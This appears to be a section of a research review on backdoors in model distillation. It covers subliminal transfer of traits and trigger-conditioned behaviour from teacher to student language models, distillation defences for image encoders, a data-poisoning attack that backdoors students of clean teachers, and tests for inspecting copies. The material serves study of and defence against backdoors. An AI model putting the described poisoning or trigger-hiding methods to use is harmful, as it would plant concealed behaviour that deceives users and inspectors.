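A fully fine-tuned student and one with a small adapter can have the same loss while only the second has the backdoor. Kitkana and Arora produced a similar contrast with the MNIST set-up described earlier, in which a student learns to classify digits by matching the teacher's "ghost" outputs on random noise. At each step, they compared the gradient $g$ of this matching loss with the gradient $h$ of the loss for classifying digits. Whenever the two pointed partly in the same direction, they removed the shared part:

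$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h .$$

The matching loss fell just as quickly as before, but the student's accuracy on digits averaged only 10.14% over 100 runs, about what guessing would give, compared with 55.28% without the intervention. The two gradients had been almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, so a very small part of each update produced nearly all of what the student inherited.

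The optimiser can make a similar difference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained students with either plain gradient descent or Adam. Both groups reached a similarly low loss, but only the students trained with Adam acquired the teacher's preference. However, Feng and colleagues did achieve transfer with plain gradient descent by using more varied data and a much higher learning rate.

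In all these cases, many different sets of weights give nearly the same outputs on the training inputs, so we can't tell them apart by how well they fit. By the earlier bound on disagreement, if none of those inputs contains the trigger, even perfect agreement on them doesn't limit how much the copy and the original differ on triggered inputs. A student that reproduces its teacher's number lists perfectly could therefore have the whole backdoor or none of it.

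A low loss on clean data therefore doesn't show whether the student is safe, and an owner can't assume that an accurate stolen copy has the watermark. Choosing the student that fits best doesn't reliably avoid a hidden trait either. When Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate by the loss on new number lists, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred, but a preference for cats still transferred at low ranks. Only a test with the trigger, or something close to it, can distinguish the two kinds of student.

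### What carries the trait?

Researchers disagree about how number lists can transmit a trait. Blank and colleagues argue that the student mainly learns a single steering vector, a fixed direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They measured the average shift that an instruction to love cats causes in the teacher's activations. Adding this shift to a model without the instruction made its number lists transfer the preference, and removing it from a teacher with the instruction almost eliminated the transfer. Training on the lists also moved the student's activations in a similar direction, and reversing that movement removed over half of the preference.

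This account may not fully explain why only some preferences transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and for four of them, the steering vector couldn't make the model prefer the animal. None of those four preferences transferred to a student, which fits the account. But Feng and colleagues later transferred two of them, for rabbits and frogs, to the same model with a rank-1 adapter and a tuned learning rate. Although they ran each only once, the result suggests that the earlier failures were due at least partly to the training settings.

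Some traits also seem too complex for one vector. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher was trained to count letters and then answered ordinary instructions. A student trained on the text of those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. The best steering vector the researchers found reached 48.8%. On questions where the count was higher than any in the teacher's training, the student got 11.1% right and the vector got none. This shows that one vector in one layer can't reproduce everything the student learned, though it might still account for much of it.

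A single vector can create a backdoor, even though the same vector is present whatever the prompt says. Later layers can combine the vector with the name in the prompt, so its effect can depend on the name. The teacher in the sampled-text experiment got its backdoor from such a vector.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) that students learn a disproportionate amount from a small number of "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. This doesn't explain how students turn those tokens into a preference, so they could still be learning a steering vector.

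The signal can also be as simple as how often each number appears, rather than a particular choice at a particular position. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, even though each number was independent of the others and of the prompt. In OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%, so the signal seems to take different forms in different models.

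A third explanation is that the teacher and student share accidental connections in their weights, for example between owls and certain numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Preferences then transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened transfer if the number lists reflected meaningful associations. The result supports this explanation, but the noise may also have made the models easier to change by fine-tuning.

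Hadley and Gultepe also dispute part of the steering-vector account. They found a clear steering vector in students whose teacher had one, but not in students whose teacher got its preference from an instruction. This may conflict with Blank and colleagues' results partly because Blank and colleagues derived the vector from the instruction itself, while Hadley and Gultepe derived it from questions about the animal, which may affect the model differently. However, that difference doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on number lists from instructed teachers.

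If transfer depends on accidental connections, it should be weak between unrelated models. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from another model family scored 9.5% at counting letters after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, versus 9.3% for its control. But Tang and colleagues found that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, though usually much less strongly in Pythia. With on-policy distillation, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

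The students in the on-policy result could learn from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which makes the result less surprising. When Tang and colleagues removed the names from the loss in a related experiment, almost none of the preference passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. They tested only preferences, not backdoors.

### Transfer at zero frequency

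In the main *Beyond Owls* experiment, neither the trigger nor any part of it appeared in the students' training data, but the students still had an average conditional gap of 23.5 points. This shows that a student can inherit a backdoor without seeing its trigger. The data contained no names or French words, so filtering them out would have made no difference.

It also shows that a backdoor can affect a teacher's output when the trigger is absent. Mansurov and colleagues had argued that a backdoor leaves that output unchanged, which would make transfer impossible here. The students learned the backdoor only from the teachers' probabilities on number lists, so those probabilities must have contained some trace of it. The researchers made the trace easier to learn by selecting the lists most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

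The student, Qwen, had never seen the trigger during distillation, but it had already learned to recognise female names and write French, so it only needed to connect the two. This would explain why the backdoor worked almost as well with unseen names as with trained ones. A meaningless string might be much harder to inherit as a trigger, because the student may have no existing feature that responds to it. Sumit and colleagues found no specific response to a rare string in students that hadn't seen it, but the students had different base models from their teachers, which could also explain why the trigger didn't transfer.

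Shared features are the most likely explanation for transfer without exposure to the trigger, since the planted response must depend partly on weights that also affect number lists. But the researchers didn't measure whether the gradients for number lists and female names overlap. Feng and colleagues' results also show that shared features alone aren't enough. Their students had the same teacher, starting weights and number lists, yet some acquired the backdoor and others didn't, depending on how much of each student could change during training.

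Trigger words can still make transfer much stronger when they appear in a student's data, as De Muri and colleagues showed by putting them back in.

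## Can distillation clean a model, or a copy reveal what the original hides?

Most backdoors disappear when a student model learns from clean data, so developers have tried distilling suspect models to clean them. An inspector may also copy a model to find out what it does, but this can expose a backdoor only if the copy keeps it, which is the outcome that cleaning is meant to prevent.

### Cleaning image encoders

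Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested distillation on image encoders, which developers download and build classifiers on. They used two attacks to plant backdoors in encoders trained on CIFAR-10, and built classifiers for traffic signs, house numbers and STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The defender had 5% of the clean training images and didn't know the trigger.

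The defender fine-tunes the backdoored encoder on the clean images to make a teacher, then trains a student to match it on the same images. Han and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the teacher, three starting points for the student and six losses. Plain fine-tuning gave a better teacher than pruning or trigger reconstruction, which lowered accuracy more. The loss they recommend trains the student to be most active in the same parts of the image as the teacher. The table shows averages over both attacks and all three tasks, using the fine-tuned teacher and this loss.

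| Encoder | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| Fine-tuned on clean images, no distillation | 68.9% | 17.8% |
| Student that starts as a copy of the backdoored encoder | 70.1% | 18.4% |
| Student that starts from random weights | 69.9% | 11.7% |
| Student that has already trained on the clean images | 69.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning the teacher. Distilling the fine-tuned teacher back into the backdoored encoder, a method called neural attention distillation, does not lower the attack success rate (ASR) further. The encoder may keep whatever the clean images don't change, like the linear student described earlier.

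Han and colleagues recommend the student in the last row, which lost 4.9 points of accuracy. That student did best on average across the four kinds of teacher, but with the fine-tuned teacher a student with random weights did just as well. The two best loss functions gave similar results, with an ASR of 12.1% for activity maps and 13.9% for matching the features directly. Small differences are unreliable here because at least three results are identical to two decimal places in different set-ups, which suggests copying errors. The abstract reports a reduction from 80.87% to 27.51%, which is misleading because the first figure averages both attacks and the second covers only one.

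The remaining 12% may overstate how much of the backdoor is left. Han and colleagues' ASR counts every triggered test image, including those that really belong to the target class. STL10 has ten equally common classes, so even a perfect classifier would score 10%, and the distilled encoders scored 11% to 12%. The paper doesn't report the ASR of an encoder that never had a backdoor, which would show how much of that score is due to the backdoor. On house numbers, one attack still reached 28.5%, so distillation probably didn't remove the backdoor completely.

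The method did much worse against BLTO, an attack that tunes the trigger and the encoder's features together. Distillation reduced BLTO's ASR only from 52.45% to 40.95%, while it reduced another recent attack's from 76.68% to 11.37%. Han and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between the backdoor and ordinary image features. They didn't measure the entanglement, but their explanation is consistent with the watermarks that survive extraction because of entanglement.

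### Cleaning the teacher's features

When a student learns to match a teacher's internal activations, the defender can alter those activations first. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, found that activations vary at least 30% more in backdoored models than in clean ones. Their method, RobustKD, adds a correction to the teacher's activations $F$ in each layer that the student matches:

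$$F'=F+m\,p,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(B(F'),y\big)+\mathrm{Var}(F').$$

The tensor $p$ has the same size as $F$, and $m$ sets the strength of the correction. The variance term pushes the corrected activations closer together. The cross-entropy term, in which $B$ is the teacher's output layer, keeps them useful for predicting the correct label $y$. The student then matches $F'$ instead of $F$.

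Chen and colleagues tested RobustKD on two backdoors that survive this kind of distillation. One was the latent backdoor that Yao and colleagues designed for fine-tuning. The other, CKD, uses the trigger to drive chosen neurons in the teacher to a fixed value. Across 12 combinations of dataset and models, the average attack success rate after ordinary distillation was 71% for the latent backdoor and 85% for CKD. RobustKD reduced these to 5% and 7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average and 6 points in the worst case.

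These results are hard to reproduce in practice because $m$ is chosen for high accuracy and a low ASR, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR. An attacker who knows about the defence can train the teacher to keep its variance low, which raised the ASR in students to between 13% and 19%. RobustKD doesn't work when the student matches the teacher's output probabilities, which is the usual form of distillation. The paper doesn't report results for students of clean teachers, so some of the 71% and 85% could come from triggers that fool any network.

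### Newer backdoors and known triggers

Both of these defences date from 2024, and attackers have since built backdoors specifically to survive distillation. Cleaning the teacher before distillation nearly eliminated one such backdoor, BackWeak, from the student. Wang and Zhao, whose tests included neural attention distillation, conclude that these backdoors are "inherently fragile" when a defender fine-tunes the teacher substantially and realigns its features.

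*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that distillation alone gave no protection against. The attacker searches for a pattern that many ordinary images already have and changes only the labels of some images that contain it. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by adding the pattern to another image. The attack success rate stayed above 96% after distillation on clean data. Many of the images used to train the student already contain the pattern, as with INK's high-contrast trigger.

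A defender who has identified the trigger can use distillation more directly. *TMT* and another 2026 paper both train a backdoored model to imitate a frozen copy of itself. The copy sees only the clean input, while the student sees both the clean and the triggered version. For a robot that chooses actions from camera images, *TMT* (2026) uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi_S(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2+\|\pi_S(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2\Big].$$

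Here $\pi$ is the frozen model, $\pi_S$ the student, $u$ the instruction, $o$ a clean camera image and $\tilde o$ the same scene with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to act as if the trigger were absent. The frozen model is never given images with the trigger, so its outputs don't show the planted response. The researchers keep the image pairs comparable by carrying out the same actions in a clean environment and in one with the trigger.

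*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to text models that fill in masked words. The method needs only a small set of clean prompts, not a clean reference model or correct answers. Fu and colleagues propose a similar defence for on-policy distillation, but it has to guess which word might be the trigger. All of these methods may leave a backdoor in place if the defender hasn't found its trigger.

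### What a copy says about its original

Copies lose most backdoors, so a clean copy is weak evidence that the original is clean, however well the two models agree overall. A backdoor in the copy is better evidence that the original has one, but the copy may have picked it up from another source.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the method of copying. Let $\pi$ now be the share of originals that have a backdoor. Let $s$ be the share of backdoored originals whose copies lead the inspector to report a backdoor, and $f$ the same share for clean originals. Then

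$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)},$$

$$P(\text{backdoored}\mid\text{one found})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table uses invented values of $s$ and $f$ and assumes that 10% of originals have a backdoor.

| $s$ | $f$ | Original is backdoored, if the inspector finds none in the copy | Original is backdoored, if the inspector finds one in the copy |
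|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 9.9% | 18% |
| 60% | 1% | 4.3% | 87% |
| 60% | 20% | 5.3% | 25% |

In the first row, finding no backdoor in the copy lowers the probability that the original has one only from 10% to 9.9%. The older language-model backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested would fall roughly in this row, since none of them clearly transferred. The value of $s$ also includes the inspector's chance of trying the right trigger, so it can be low even for a backdoor that always transfers. The last two rows differ only in how often copies of clean models seem to have a backdoor, but the probability that the original has a backdoor after a positive result is 87% in one and 25% in the other.

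Copying a model can expose behaviour that direct inspection misses. In *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025), Chen and colleagues found teacher models that pass inspection but whose students show the planted behaviour.

### A backdoored copy of a clean model

*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* shows that distilling a clean teacher can produce a backdoored student if an attacker poisons the distillation data. The attacker slightly alters pictures of deer until the teacher classifies them as frogs, adds a white square to each one, checks that the teacher's classification hasn't changed, and puts the pictures into the student's training data. The student learns to associate the square with frogs. At test time, adding the square to an unaltered picture of a deer makes the student misclassify it, but doesn't affect the teacher's classification.

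The alteration is necessary because without it, a clean teacher's probabilities counteract the wrong labels. The researchers compared their attack with ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker adds the square to otherwise unaltered pictures of deer and labels them "frog". On CIFAR-10, the ASR of ordinary poisoning fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as the student's loss gave more weight to the teacher's probabilities and less to the labels. With altered pictures, the teacher's probabilities support the wrong label, and the ASR stayed above roughly 80% at every weighting. One common method of altering the pictures gave an ASR of 99% even when the student learned from the teacher alone.

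The attack success rate (ASR) was about 75% when the attacker replaced only 10% of the deer pictures, or about 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When all the deer pictures were poisoned, the ASR was at least 99% at every student size tested, so smaller students were no safer. An inspector can avoid this particular problem by distilling with data from a trusted source, but a user who examines someone else's distilled model usually can't.

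Even a copy that inherits a backdoor may mislead researchers about how the backdoor works in the original. Sumit and colleagues trained three Gemma teachers to refuse requests that ended with a two-letter trigger. The teachers also refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests with the trigger in the middle, but their students refused only 10% to 14% of these. Studying the students would suggest that the trigger works only at the end. The students' training data contained the trigger only at the end, and students trained without a teacher had the same restriction.

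A copy's backdoor can also be triggered by more inputs than the original's. In another experiment, the trigger was a sentence asking the model to keep the regulatory climate in mind. When requests ended instead with a sentence about the form of the answer, such as a request to be concise, the Qwen teachers refused about 7% of them and their students refused about 27%.

### Decision trees and other readable copies

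All these students are neural networks, but an inspector would rather have a copy that a person can read, such as a decision tree. A limited search found no studies that fit decision trees to models with planted triggers. The search didn't cover sparse or simplified replacement networks, so tests of those may exist. The following claims about readable copies are therefore extrapolated from ordinary students and from how trees learn.

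*What Do You See?* (2020) comes closest. It tests seven explanation methods on image classifiers with planted triggers. The methods highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. Because the researchers know where the trigger is, they can check whether the highlighted area matches it. But the methods explain the original model's answer to an image that already contains the trigger, whereas an inspector with a surrogate hopes to discover the trigger from ordinary inputs.

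A decision tree will probably miss most rare triggers. At each step, the training algorithm adds the question that best separates inputs with different answers. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed the answers are, equals $2q(1-q)$ for two possible answers, where $q$ is the share of inputs with one of them.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three trigger words each appear independently in 10% of prompts, and that the model gives the planted answer only when all three appear together, which happens in 0.1% of prompts. The impurity is $2\times0.001\times0.999=0.001998$. Splitting on the first word puts all the planted answers into a group with 10% of the prompts, where their share is 1%. This lowers the average impurity to $0.1\times2\times0.01\times0.99=0.00198$, a reduction of only 0.000018. A split that perfectly separates two equally common ordinary answers reduces impurity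 by 0.5, about 28,000 times as much. A tree small enough to read would therefore use all its splits on the ordinary task and never test for the trigger.

A trigger like INK's would be easier to find. If 1% of images have high contrast and all of them get the planted label, a single split on contrast reduces impurity by about 0.02, over a thousand times more than the split on the first word. But the tree can split on contrast only if the inspector has included it among the features. If the features describe only the objects in the picture, these labels would look like unexplained errors.

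Trees also lack the weights and gradients that let a student inherit a backdoor from number lists, so a readable surrogate probably loses more backdoors than a neural student does. Nobody seems to have measured the difference.

### Checks before trusting a copy

The tester should measure how much the model's behavior differs on the same inputs with and without the trigger. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, one student distilled from a clean teacher on clean data classified 39% of chihuahua images as Egyptian cats when they contained the trigger, a white square. The paper doesn't report how often the student made this mistake without the square, so the square may have had no effect. Replacing the trigger with other strings or patterns gives a stricter test.

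Control students show where a backdoor came from. If a student of a clean teacher shows the same behaviour after training on the same data, the cause may be poisoned data or a trigger that fools any network. A second student of a clean teacher, trained on data from another source, can help tell these two causes apart. Sumit and colleagues also recommend training a student on the same prompts without a teacher, to see whether the poisoned examples alone are enough to create the backdoor.

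For text, the tester should judge the behaviour rather than the exact wording, as Mansurov and colleagues did, and check a sample of the judgements against human labels.

The test inputs should also differ from the data used to fit the copy. The students in *Beyond Owls* inherited a backdoor that testing on more number lists would never have revealed, and Feng and colleagues found that a close fit to such lists doesn't show how much of the backdoor a student has. If a trigger could appear in several places, each place needs a test, as the Gemma students show.

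An inspector who still has the original can test it on any suspicious input found using the copy. If the original responds the same way and clean models of the same kind don't, the inspector has direct evidence from the original and no longer needs to rely on the copy. If the original doesn't respond that way, the inspector has ruled out that input but not other triggers.
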